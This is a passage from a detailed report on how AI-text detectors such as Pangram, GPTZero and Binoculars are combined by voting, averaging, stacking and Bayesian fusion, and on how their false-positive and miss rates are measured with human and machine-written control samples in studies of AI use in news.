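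Ansari and colleagues based another finding on GPTZero's sentence scores alone, not on the vote. In the opinion pieces labelled AI-written, the first 40% of sentences were the most likely to be AI and the last 20% the least likely. The researchers suggest that writers let AI start an article and write the ending themselves. That could be right, but GPTZero is a closed program, and the paper does not compare the pattern with GPTZero's scores for human articles, whose openings might also score higher.

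### Do detectors make the same mistakes?

The web study by Visokay and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on whether detectors make the same errors. They ran Binoculars and the free Pangram model on 1.77 million English-language pages from before 2022 and treated every flag as an error. If the detectors' errors were independent, both would be expected to flag 5,422 of the same pages, and they flagged 5,278. The correlation between their flags was practically zero (−0.002).

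The two detectors tend to make errors on different kinds of page. On English-only pages of at least 1,800 characters, the Pangram model flagged 5.9% and Binoculars 1.3%. On English-only pages under 900 characters, the Pangram model flagged 3.7% and Binoculars 6.9%. On bilingual pages, the Pangram model flagged 28.5% and Binoculars 2.8%.

These opposite patterns reduce the number of joint errors and can hide some agreement between the detectors on pages of the same kind. Multiplying the rates separately for bilingual pages and for each length of English-only page predicts about 4,960 joint flags. The observed number is about 6% higher, so the detectors are very slightly dependent within groups of comparable pages.

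This result comes from pairing a zero-shot detector with a trained one on web pages of all kinds. It does not carry over to two zero-shot detectors and may not carry over to news.

Human text can also mislead many detectors at once. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a 2023 test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, a detector wrongly flagged 61.3% of them. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, about a fifth, and 89 were flagged by at least one. If the errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most three essays. After the researchers used AI to revise the essays, the average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%, which suggests that the detectors were all reacting to plain and predictable wording. Current detectors are much better than those of 2023, but the example shows that even a unanimous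 vote can be wrong.

Even detectors that work differently tend to miss the same AI-written articles. Visokay and colleagues measured this on RAID, a public benchmark of texts from many language models, mostly 2023-era ones. The free Pangram model and Binoculars each caught about 72% of 2,891 AI texts. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 220 of these texts, but the published figures imply that both missed about 380. The correlation between their misses was 0.27, and it was almost the same when the team compared only texts of similar length. On other test sets it ranged from 0.18, for texts that people had co-written with AI, to 0.48.

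Two detectors from one developer overlap far more. The correlation between the free Pangram model and the commercial Pangram 4 was 0.43 on RAID and 0.56 on the co-written texts. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the RAID texts that the free model missed, but only 4% of those that it caught. Including both in a vote would count one developer's methods, and perhaps its training data, twice. Visokay and colleagues therefore left Pangram 4 out of the statistical model they used to estimate prevalence.

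Text from some AI models is harder for every detector to recognise, while text from others is harder only for detectors of a particular design. *LLMTrace* (2025) compared two detectors built on different neural networks and ranked the AI models by how well each detector recognised their text. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.40, so one detector's weaknesses only partly predict another's.

### Averaging the flagged shares

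A researcher can calculate the share of articles each detector flags and average those shares, instead of having the detectors vote on each article. The marketing agency Graphite did this in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. It ran the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks on 55,400 English-language web articles, averaged the three shares for each quarter, and found that about half of new articles were primarily AI-generated.

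To measure false positives, Graphite used 15,700 of the articles, published between January 2020 and November 2022. Pangram flagged 1.844% of them, Copyleaks 1.836% and GPTZero 1.355%. Averaging the three detectors' results gives a false positive rate of 1.68%, or about 263 articles, whether or not the detectors err on the same articles. A two-of-three vote would have flagged 0.08%, or about 13 articles, if the errors were independent.

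That advantage again depends on the detectors' errors being independent. If the errors were nested, the vote would flag 1.836%, slightly more than the average. Graphite has all three verdicts for every article, so it could count the actual overlap, but it reports only the separate rates.

The two rules give similar results when AI writing is common but can give very different ones when it is rare. Graphite also had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each, and the three detectors missed 1.15% of them on average. With these error rates, if AI wrote 50% of the articles, the averaged share would be 50.3%, because the misses and wrong flags nearly cancel. For a newspaper where AI wrote 1% of the articles, the averaged share would be about 2.65%. A vote would give 1.08% if the detectors' errors were independent and about 2.8% if they were nested. Averaging is therefore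 adequate for the open web but a poor choice for newspapers that use little AI.

An advantage of averaging is that the result does not depend on how the detectors' errors overlap, so it can be corrected using each detector's error rates alone. However, averaging does not classify individual articles. Graphite considers it more robust than relying on one detector, and notes that the new estimates were on average 3.3 percentage points lower than those of its earlier single-detector study. This difference does not show which estimates are closer to the truth, since an average is normally lower than its highest component.

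The detectors in an average should also measure the same thing. Graphite counted an article as primarily AI if Pangram or Copyleaks attributed more than half of its content to AI, including portions Pangram labelled "AI-assisted". GPTZero's overall label does not give a proportion, so Graphite counted articles labelled either "AI" or "Mixed". GPTZero labelled 6.4% of the articles "Mixed", and some of these may have been mostly human-written.

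### What a vote misses

A stricter rule reduces wrong flags but usually misses more AI-written text. How much more depends on the detectors' sensitivity, which the Penn State study did not measure. The table applies four rules to the study's three false-positive rates, assuming the detectors' errors are independent. It uses two invented sets of sensitivities. In both, GPTZero catches 95% of AI-written articles. The other two detectors each catch 70% in the first set and 33% in the second.

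| Rule | Wrong flags in 17,000 human articles | AI articles caught, first case | AI articles caught, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector flags | 531 | almost 100% | 98% |
| At least two flag | 1 | 89% | 53% |
| All three flag | 0 | 47% | 10% |
| Average of the three shares | 177 | 78% | 54% |

In the second case, the vote catches barely half of the articles, although one of the detectors catches nearly all of them. Adding two weak detectors to a strong one can therefore make a study miss more AI writing. If each detector also misses every article that a stronger one misses, the vote catches only what the middle detector catches, which is 33% of the articles here.

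Such low sensitivities are realistic for some current text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT. With thresholds set to flag 1% of human abstracts, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model. An AI rewrite of a human abstract is probably harder to recognise than an article written by AI from the start, so the detectors could miss a smaller share of AI-written news.

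In the same study, Nakajima and Mizuno tried the opposite rule. They trained one detector for each of the 23 models, set each to flag 1% of human abstracts, and labelled an abstract AI-written if any detector flagged it. This caught at least 98.6% of the rewrites from every model but wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. That figure would have been 20.6% if the detectors' errors were independent and 1% if they were identical, so their errors partly overlapped.

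Treating the combination as one detector and setting its threshold as a whole can repair much of this damage. When Nakajima and Mizuno did that, the false-positive rate fell to about 1%, and the median share of rewrites caught was still 99.3%. However, the combination missed about one in six rewrites from Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model by Meta and the newest in the test. A single detector trained on rewrites from all 23 models missed one in three Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Combination rules, like single detectors, therefore need to be compared at the same false-positive rate.

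Özdaş and Osmanoğlu (July 2026) made such a comparison in *DWT-Fusion*, using three public benchmarks. Their method treats the probabilities that a language model assigns to successive tokens as a signal, like a sound wave, and measures how strongly it fluctuates at different scales. They combined up to 60 versions of this method, which differed in the language model, the mathematical filter or the way of summarising the fluctuations. Some combinations counted votes equally, and others gave more weight to versions that had done well on a calibration sample. "Soft" votes put the scores on a common scale and averaged them instead of counting flags.

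At the strictest limit, a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best vote caught 49% of the AI texts in HC3, a benchmark of answers by people and by ChatGPT, while the best single version of the method caught 20%. On MAGE, which mixes many kinds of text and many AI models, the votes caught between 0.02% and 0.06%, or at most about 64 of more than 100,000 AI texts. Simple scores such as the average entropy of the model's predictions did better there, but still caught only about 0.5%. On the third benchmark, the best vote caught 13%.

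Voting more than doubled the number of texts caught where the underlying signal was good, but did not help where it was poor. The 60 detectors were variants of one method, so their errors probably overlapped more than those of separately developed detectors would. The published results also come from the best voting configuration for each benchmark, so they somewhat overstate how well voting works.

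### Weights and second models

An ordinary vote gives the worst detector as much influence as the best. A weighted vote gives each detector a weight and labels a text AI-written if the detectors that flag it hold at least half of the total weight. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the first detector always determines the result, so the weights have to be fairly even for the other detectors to affect it.

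Weighting the scores instead of the flags avoids this problem, because a score also shows how confident a detector is. In *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025) combined a trained classifier, a probability score like DetectGPT's, and a classifier based on style features such as vocabulary variety and sentence length. They tried all combinations of weights in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that did best on a validation sample. The best weights were typically about 0.55 for the trained classifier, 0.30 for the probability score and 0.15 for the style classifier.

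The paper also gives the standard formula that explains why unlike detectors help:

Var(average) = Σ wₘ² Var(fₘ) + Σ wₘwₙ Cov(fₘ, fₙ), with the second sum over pairs m ≠ n

Here fₘ is the score of detector m, wₘ is its weight, and the covariance measures how much two scores vary together. For three equally variable detectors with equal weights, the variance of the average is (1 + 2r)/3 of the variance of one detector, where r is the correlation between any two of them. Averaging reduces the variance to a third if r = 0 and to about half if r = 0.27, but does not reduce it if r = 1.

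Averaging the detectors' scores reduces only random error. If all three detectors score formulaic prose too high, the average is too high as well. Kristanto and colleagues' ensemble correctly labelled 94.2% of documents in a test set that included texts from AI models the trained classifier had not seen. The remaining error rate of about 6% is too high for measuring AI use in newspapers where only a few percent of articles may be AI-written.

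A further step is stacking, which means fitting a second model to the detectors' scores. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), on detecting AI-written Korean, uses five small classifiers, each covering a different level of language. A logistic regression multiplies each classifier's probability by a fitted weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a single probability. Texts above 0.5 count as AI-written.

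The second model needs training scores from texts that the first classifiers have not seen. A classifier is unusually accurate on its own training examples, so scores from those examples would teach the second model to give those classifiers too much weight. The Korean system therefore divides its training texts into parts and scores each part with classifiers trained on the other parts. Unlike an ordinary vote, stacking can learn to reduce the joint weight of two detectors that duplicate each other. But it also needs labelled examples that resemble the articles under study, and news researchers tend to lack labelled AI-written news.

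### Bayesian fusion

Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FIBER*, a paper from November 2026, combine detectors by Bayes' rule. Their method keeps the continuous score from Fast-DetectGPT and adds the yes-or-no verdicts of 13 other detectors. The odds that a text is AI-written are

odds = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [g₁(s) ÷ g₀(s)] × [h₁(D) ÷ h₀(D)]

π is the share of AI-written texts in the labelled sample used to fit the method. g₁(s) and g₀(s) give how common the Fast-DetectGPT score s is among AI-written and human-written texts. h₁(D) and h₀(D) are the probabilities of the observed pattern of 13 verdicts, D, for each kind of text.

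Suppose that half of the sample is AI-written, the score is four times as common among AI texts as among human texts, and the pattern of verdicts is twice as common. The odds that a text is AI-written are then 1 × 4 × 2, or 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If only 5% of the sample were AI-written, the same evidence would give odds of 8 to 19, or 30%.

The difficult part is h, because multiplying the 13 detectors' separate error rates would assume that their errors are independent. Li and colleagues instead use item response theory, a method from educational testing, which treats detectors as students and texts as exam questions. The probability that a detector classifies a text correctly depends on the detector's ability and the text's difficulty. Several detectors tend to misclassify the same difficult text, so their errors are correlated, as they are in practice. Because the difficulty of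 a new text is unknown, the method averages over the difficulties of earlier human texts to get h₀ and of earlier AI texts to get h₁.

This method accounts for shared errors better than a vote does, but the gains so far are small. Li and colleagues tested it on 32,000 texts, half written by people and half by four AI models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Method | Texts classified correctly | AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
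|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT alone | 58.7% | 30% | 13% |
| Majority vote of 14 detectors | 60.4% | 37% | 16% |
| Weighted vote of 14 detectors | 59.7% | 26% | 7% |
| FIBER | 62.0% | 54% | 30% |

(The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that the paper reports.) FIBER caught the most AI text of the four, but it also wrongly flagged nearly a third of the human texts. Its AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.664, against 0.600 for Fast-DetectGPT. On the news texts alone, the highest accuracy was 59.6%, by a reduced version of FIBER, compared with 50% for random guessing. The poor results come largely from weak components, since the 14 detectors are academic ones and do not include Pangram or GPTZero.

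Fusion did not help when Li and colleagues applied what FIBER had learned to a different dataset. FIBER's AUROC was 0.889, compared with 0.922 for Fast-DetectGPT alone. A variant that re-estimated the distribution of Fast-DetectGPT scores from the new, unlabelled texts reached 0.911. The other 13 detectors' behaviour on the old texts was apparently not a good predictor of their behaviour on the new ones.

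The formula is also hard to use for news because it needs π, the share of AI-written texts, which is what a study of published news is trying to find. Li and colleagues set π to one half because they had built their collection that way. A news researcher who did the same would be assuming that AI wrote half of the articles. Visokay and colleagues instead estimate π and the detectors' error rates together from the whole collection.

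## Testing detectors on articles known to be human

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, few publishers had a practical way to produce articles with a language model. Researchers therefore use articles from before that date as human control samples and count every AI flag as an error.

Studies use different cut-off dates for articles they assume are human. Russell and colleagues treated everything from before December 2022 as human. Visokay and colleagues stopped at the end of 2021, before the GPT-3.5 models were released, and accepted that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had already written a little of the web by then. When a detector flags that text, they count it as an error, which makes the detectors look slightly worse than they are.

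### How many articles a test needs

Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers had published before December 2022. It flagged five, a false-positive rate of 0.10%. With so few errors, the count depends heavily on luck. If the true rate were exactly 0.10%, another sample of the same size could easily contain two flags, or eight. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of plausible true rates. Russell and colleagues used the Wilson interval:

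[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of flagged texts, n is the number of texts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For five flags in 5,029 texts, the formula gives 0.00138 ± 0.00095, or 0.04% to 0.23%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.01% to 0.19%, but it works badly for rare errors. If a detector makes no errors, it gives an interval of 0% to 0%, even after a test on only twenty texts.

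If a detector flags none of n human articles, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true false-positive rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is r, the chance of no flags is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and reported a false-positive rate of zero. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, or about 6% for news alone, because only 50 of the texts were news articles.

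The table shows how many human articles a researcher needs to test to be 95% confident that a detector's false positive rate is below a given limit, depending on how many of those articles the detector flags.

| Human articles flagged | Articles needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Articles needed to show a rate below 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 470,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 1,050,000 |

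The first row gives the minimum number of articles. A detector that wrongly flags 0.05% of human articles has only a 22% chance of flagging none of 3,000 human articles. A researcher would need about 20,000 articles to have a four-in-five chance of showing that this detector's rate is below 0.1%.

Emi (2025), in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, gives Pangram's false-positive rate on news as 0.001%, a figure that Russell and colleagues quote. He writes that the company's large test sets contain between 10,000 and 10 million texts, but doesn't give the size of the news set. In the company's 2024 technical report, the same rate probably represented one error in about 71,000 articles, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.007%. The company has therefore observed a rate of 0.001% but has not shown that the true rate is that low.

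Outside researchers have tested too few texts to check Pangram's figure of 0.001% for news. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts, a rate of 0.02% with an interval from 0.0005% to 0.11%. Emi's figure for abstracts is also 0.001%. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 would contain a wrong flag about one time in twenty, so the result suggests a higher rate but doesn't establish one. Russell and colleagues counted five flags in 5,029 opinion pieces, which would be practically impossible at a rate of 0.001%, so the company's news figure does not apply to opinion pieces as they counted them.

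### The measured rates

Researchers and companies have measured false positive rates that differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. Pangram's model card for a version after 3.2 gives a rate of 0.03% for news in several languages, about thirty times Emi's figure.

| Detector | Human texts | Flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, early 2025 | News articles (Emi) | 0.001% | sample size not given |
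| Pangram, version after 3.2 | 100,199 multilingual news texts (Pangram) | 0.03% | 0.02–0.04% |
| Pangram 2.0 | 5,029 opinion pieces (Russell and colleagues) | 0.10% | 0.04–0.23% |
| Pangram, April 2026 | 15,700 web articles (Graphite) | 1.84% | 1.6–2.1% |
| Copyleaks, May 2026 | The same articles | 1.84% | 1.6–2.1% |
| GPTZero, April 2026 | The same articles | 1.36% | 1.2–1.5% |
| Free Pangram model | 1.34 million English-only pages (Visokay and colleagues) | 4.5% | ±0.04 points |
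| Free Pangram model | About 433,000 bilingual pages | 28.5% | ±0.1 points |
| Pangram 4 | 20,100 pages in all languages | 0.01% | 0.003–0.04% |

Detectors from one developer produced both the lowest and the highest rates. The differences are much too large for the intervals to explain, since the intervals cover only chance variation within each sample. Several other explanations are possible, and some can be tested.

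### The detector or the pages

Visokay and colleagues ran two Pangram models on the same pages, so differences in the results come from the detector rather than the text. The pages come from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies part of the public web about once a month. They drew 670 pages at random from each of 30 copies made before 2022, and ran Pangram 4 on up to 750 words of each page. It flagged 2 of the 20,100 pages, while the free Pangram model had flagged 1,593, or 7.9%. Pangram 4 marked no passage on those 1,593 pages as AI-written or AI-assisted.

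The flags from the free model were therefore almost certainly errors and not early machine text. The two models tend to miss the same AI texts, so if the flagged pages had contained much AI writing, Pangram 4 would probably have found some of it too. Two errors also fit the company's own rate for Pangram 4, 0.0041%, which comes from a test on a million English web texts, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*. At that rate the expected number is 0.8, and a sample would contain two or more about one time in five. (Pangram Labs gave the team free use of its detector but had no say in the research. In the newspaper audit, two of the company's staff were among the co-authors.)

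Versions of the commercial detector also differ, though by less. Pangram's card for version 3.1 lists a false-positive rate of 0.07% on 100,119 multilingual news texts, more than twice the later rate of 0.03%. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that Pangram 4 makes 14 times fewer false positives than its predecessor. Because a false-positive rate applies to one version, a study that cites a rate for "Pangram" has to show that it used the version tested.

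Pew Research Center's check of its detector leads to a similar result. Bestvater and colleagues scored 62,370 English pages from seven crawls with both the free model and the commercial Pangram 3.3. The two agreed on 96% of pages, which sounds better than it is, because both models call most pages human. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

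Pew reports a kappa of 0.61, so the agreement expected by chance must have been about 90%. Two detectors that each flagged 5% or 6% of pages at random would agree about that often. If the two models flagged equal shares of pages, each flagged about 63% of the pages that the other did. Pew reports that the shares were similar, but it had chosen the free model's threshold to make them similar.

On crawls from before ChatGPT, the free model flagged about 1% of pages and Pangram 3.3 flagged very few. Pew attributes most of the 1% to misclassified human text. Visokay and colleagues found 4.5% with the same free model. Part of the gap comes from sampling, because Pew drew pages at random, while Visokay and colleagues deliberately took many pages from the most linked-to sites. The free model flagged 7.9% of English-only pages in the most linked-to group, about 900 sites that include WordPress.org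 and the Internet Archive. It flagged between 2.5% and 2.7% in the two least linked-to groups, which hold most of the web's pages. Weighting each group by its share of pages lowers the 4.5% to about 3.2%. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the teams' thresholds and text extraction.

### Templates and leftover text

Page templates could explain why errors cluster on particular sites. A detector that reacts to a standard sidebar or boilerplate will flag every page that carries it, and the sites in the most central group contribute many pages each. But the effect depends on the detector. The free Pangram model flagged 5.2% of pages on .com sites and 2.2% on .edu sites, while Binoculars flagged 3.0% and 4.9%. Pangram 4 flagged almost none of the same pages. Templates probably raise the error rate of a weak detector much more than that of a strong one.

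Menus and other leftover text are a less convincing cause. Pew ran its detector on the whole body text of each page without removing menus, and still found a lower rate than Visokay and colleagues, who extracted the main text first. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different thresholds. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that metadata sometimes remained in their newspaper articles, but expect it to have only a marginal effect.

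Common Crawl's language labels describe the whole captured page, so an article in Polish with an English menu can count as bilingual. Visokay and colleagues scored all bilingual pages with the English version of the detector and its English threshold. Many of the errors on these pages may come from applying a threshold set on English text to other languages. Binoculars flagged only 2.8% of the same pages, so not every detector has trouble with them. Researchers who study Spanish-language or bilingual newspapers need a control sample in those languages.

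Clustering also makes the usual intervals too narrow, because the Wilson formula assumes that each article is a separate draw. If articles come in groups of m and errors within a group have a correlation of c, the sampling variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c. Suppose the 5,029 opinion pieces came from about 250 writers with 20 pieces each, and errors on pieces by the same writer had a correlation of 0.2. The factor would be 4.8, so the sample would be only as informative as about 1,050 independent pieces, and the interval would run from 0.02% to 0.55%. A control sample with a few articles from each of many newspapers is more informative than one of the same size from a single newspaper. Visokay and colleagues left this clustering out of their statistical model because a separate term for each of half a million sites would have required too much computation.

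### Old dates on newer text

Graphite's control articles differ from the others because their text was collected years after their stated publication dates. The company took them from a crawl made in March 2026 and selected those whose pages gave a publication date between January 2020 and November 2022. If a publisher rewrote an article with AI in 2024 and kept the original date, the control sample would include it as a human text.

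Older texts are sometimes changed with AI after publication. Russell and colleagues found a reporter who had republished older work in AI-assisted versions, and compared the new articles with archived copies of the 2021 originals. Desai and colleagues excluded some pre-2022 web pages from their human texts because someone had later added AI-written summaries to them.

The error rates also suggest that AI had rewritten some of the articles. The Decoder's figures imply that Pangram 4's predecessor had a false positive rate of about 0.06%, which would mean about nine flags in Graphite's 15,700 articles, but Pangram flagged about 290. GPTZero flagged about 213, where its rate in the *Washington Post* test by Ansari and colleagues would predict about 20. Copyleaks flagged about 288, where the company's own figure of 0.2%, as quoted by Emi, would predict 31. All three companies' detectors flagged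 about ten to thirty times as many articles as expected, which would be an odd coincidence if their errors were unrelated, but AI-rewritten text would raise all three counts.

The other possibility is that ordinary web articles are harder than newspaper articles for all three detectors to classify. Pew's comparison makes this less likely, because Pangram 3.3 flagged very little on pages that Common Crawl captured before ChatGPT's release. Looking up copies of the flagged articles archived before 2022 would settle the question. Counting how many articles all three detectors flagged would be a simpler check, and Graphite has published the classifications needed for it. If the rewriting explanation is right, Graphite's rates overstate detector error, and Pangram's true error rate on these articles could be well under 1%.

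Wrong dates can also add human text to the recent sample, when a publisher gives an old article a new date. Pew found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of pages. Researchers can avoid both problems by using the date on which an archive captured the text. Visokay and colleagues did this with the crawls, and Russell and colleagues took their opinion pieces from ProQuest, a database of newspaper archives.

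### The kind of text and the choice of label

Pangram's false positive rates vary widely with the kind of text. Emi reports 0.004% for academic essays, 0.05% for poems, 0.07% for how-to articles and 0.23% for recipes, which is 230 times the rate for news. He expects the detector to do best on texts of more than a couple of hundred words in complete sentences, and advises against using it on lists of data or writing based on templates. Some news is written that way, including weather forecasts, results pages and market summaries. The company doesn't report a separate rate for these, and the opinion pieces that Russell and colleagues used as a control include none of them.

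The false-positive rate also depends on which labels count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT. Both had very low false-positive rates for the label "AI". GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted essays labeled "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts, and Pangram's rate was also much higher with "mixed" included. Because each applicant submitted several essays, the share of applicants with at least one wrong flag was higher than the share of essays wrongly flagged. Similarly, a newspaper or reporter with hundreds of articles will have a few wrong flags, even with an excellent detector.

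Russell and colleagues counted "mixed" as AI use in their test, so the 0.10% is based on the same definition they applied to recent articles. Emi does not say how he treated the label, so differing definitions may explain part of the difference between his 0.001% and their 0.10%.

### Which human writers detectors flag

In the best-known finding about unfair errors, from 2023, seven detectors wrongly flagged most of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the same detectors classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays to imitate non-native writing, the detectors flagged many more of them. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the others.

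These results describe detectors that are now more than three years old, and later tests have had mixed results. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites Turnitin's report that its detector wrongly flagged non-native writers significantly more often only in texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. Most news articles are longer than that. The link between non-native writing and low perplexity also does not hold in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) compared Czech essays and found that those by non-native speakers were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the opposite of the English result.

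The strongest evidence about current detectors comes from Desai and colleagues, whose collection included 657 essays by English learners. Pangram 4.1 made no errors on a set of human documents, and if that set included all of these essays, its false positive rate on English learners is below about 0.5%. That would rule out error rates like those of 2023, but it could not show a small difference between native and non-native writers.

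Older and free detectors can still mistake human writing for AI writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), one of whom works for the commercial editing service Wordvice, ran 13 detectors with default settings on manuscripts that non-native researchers had sent to Wordvice from 2018 to 2022. The simplest detectors, which measure only how predictable the words are, flagged nearly every manuscript. Binoculars flagged 0.0% and Fast-DetectGPT 25.2%. Fast-DetectGPT had flagged about 3% in the *Washington Post* test, so a detector's error rate can differ eightfold between kinds of text. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it shows that some detectors fail on academic English but not whether they flag non-native writers more often.

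Each manuscript existed in two versions, the author's and one that a native-speaking editor had corrected by hand without changing the content. The edits were modest, and the median length changed by only 6.5 words. Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while that of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. Scores changed more when the editing was heavier. Newspapers also employ editors who correct reporters' copy and impose a house style, so a control sample should consist of published articles, not drafts or other unedited prose. Articles from the newspaper being studied are better still, since they have gone through the same editing.

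There is less evidence about other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI-generated text. It notes that researchers had shown non-native English writing to be unusually predictable, but nobody had shown this for autistic people's writing.

In newspapers, the group at risk of being wrongly flagged would be guest contributors, such as politicians and executives, whose style might resemble AI writing. Russell and colleagues' detector flagged guests much more often than staff columnists. Style alone is unlikely to explain this later difference unless the guests' style has changed. The opinion pages of the three newspapers also carried guest articles in 2022, and the detector flagged only five pieces in total from that year.

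### Why old controls go stale

Developers train detectors on the same kind of text that researchers use as controls. If a control article was in the training set, the detector has already learned to label it human, so the test will underestimate the detector's errors. Outside researchers usually cannot check for this because companies do not publish their training data. Pangram warns in its model card that public benchmarks lose their value after release because developers can easily train on them.

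Articles held back from training can still be too easy a test if they come from the same collection as the training articles. Emi describes an early version of a detector that did very well on held-back Wikipedia articles but badly on ones his staff had collected by hand. The human articles in the public dataset had oddly formatted phonetic spellings of names, and the detector had learned to treat that formatting as a sign of human writing.

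Zero-shot detectors can be biased the other way. Language models learn from old news and web pages, and Binoculars tends to flag text that they have memorised. It could wrongly flag an old article that many websites have copied, but not a new one by the same reporter. Some commercial detectors also do worse on older writing. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three of them on 495 human passages, and all 19 of Originality.ai's wrong flags were on texts from before ChatGPT.

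People's writing may also have changed since 2022, as they read AI prose every day and pick up its vocabulary. Testing detectors on older articles cannot measure this change, and more recent articles may not all be human-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged none of the published scientific abstracts it was run on from 2013 to 2015, and 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. The paper does not treat the second figure as a false-positive rate, because many of the recent authors may have used AI. Desai and colleagues had the same problem with 1,000 recent news articles. Their prompted detectors flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram had labelled human, depending on the model.

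Visokay and colleagues allow for such a change by letting each detector's false-positive rate move once after the control period and then stay at its new level. The assumed size of the move is a judgement. On their main setting, a rate of 4.5% before 2022 could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7% to 11% afterwards, and the model then narrows this range using the recent pages. The range is wide because the control pages contain no information about how people write now.

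Recent text that somebody watched being written would be a better control, but such samples are small. Visokay and colleagues used one, AITDNA, in which recruited authors wrote essays and scientific texts, 95 of them without AI. Flagging none of the 95 would show only that a detector's false-positive rate is below about 3%. To show a rate below 0.1% on current news, a researcher would have to observe the writing of at least 3,000 articles.

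## Testing detectors on articles known to be machine-written

Researchers can use old articles to measure how often a detector flags human writing, but not how often it misses AI writing. For that, they need articles they know a language model wrote. Newsrooms seldom say which of their articles are machine-written, so researchers generate their own.

### Making a known-machine sample

Graphite started from web articles published before November 2022. For each one, it took three steps:

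1. It had GPT-5 summarise the article in 100 words.
2. It gave the summary to a language model and asked for a full article.
3. It ran the new article through Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero, and counted a miss whenever a detector classified it as primarily human.

The summary keeps the subject of the original article but little of its wording, so the generated articles cover the same topics as real ones. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote 2,000 articles. The table shows the share of these articles that each detector missed.

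| Detector | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.35% | 3.50% | 0.35% | 1.40% |
| Copyleaks | 0.40% | 4.90% | 0.60% | 1.97% |
| GPTZero | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.07% |

Pangram missed 70 of the Gemini articles and Copyleaks missed 98, but each missed only 7 to 12 articles from each of the other two models. The average miss rate treats the three models as equally common. Copyleaks would miss about one AI article in 20 at a newspaper that used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one in 250 at a newspaper that used GPT-5. Researchers usually don't know which model a newspaper uses, so they don't know which rate applies.

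Epoch AI got a different result for the same model. Pangram caught all 99 passages that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from one-line prompts. If Pangram's true miss rate were 3.5%, it would catch all 99 only about 3% of the time, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. A miss rate, like a false-positive rate, applies to one version of a detector and one kind of text, and the two tests differed in both. Epoch AI used blog posts, fiction and science writing of about 500 words, which may be easier to detect than Graphite's articles. It also used a newer version of Pangram. Graphite ran its test in April 2026, and Pangram released version 3.3 that May. The model card lists better detection of text from the latest models, and of long AI-generated texts, among that version's improvements.

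### Jabarian and Imas: six genres and four detectors

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai with RoBERTa, an open classifier trained on GPT-2 output. The two economists declare no conflicts of interest and received funding from the University of Chicago and a Google research programme.

The test started with 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then each wrote a counterpart to every passage, with instructions to keep its substance and structure but not its wording. The human news articles averaged 460 words, and the AI ones averaged between 431 and 458, depending on the model.

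The detectors' scores are not on a common scale, so Jabarian and Imas chose thresholds for each detector by Youden's method, which maximises

J = sensitivity − false-positive rate

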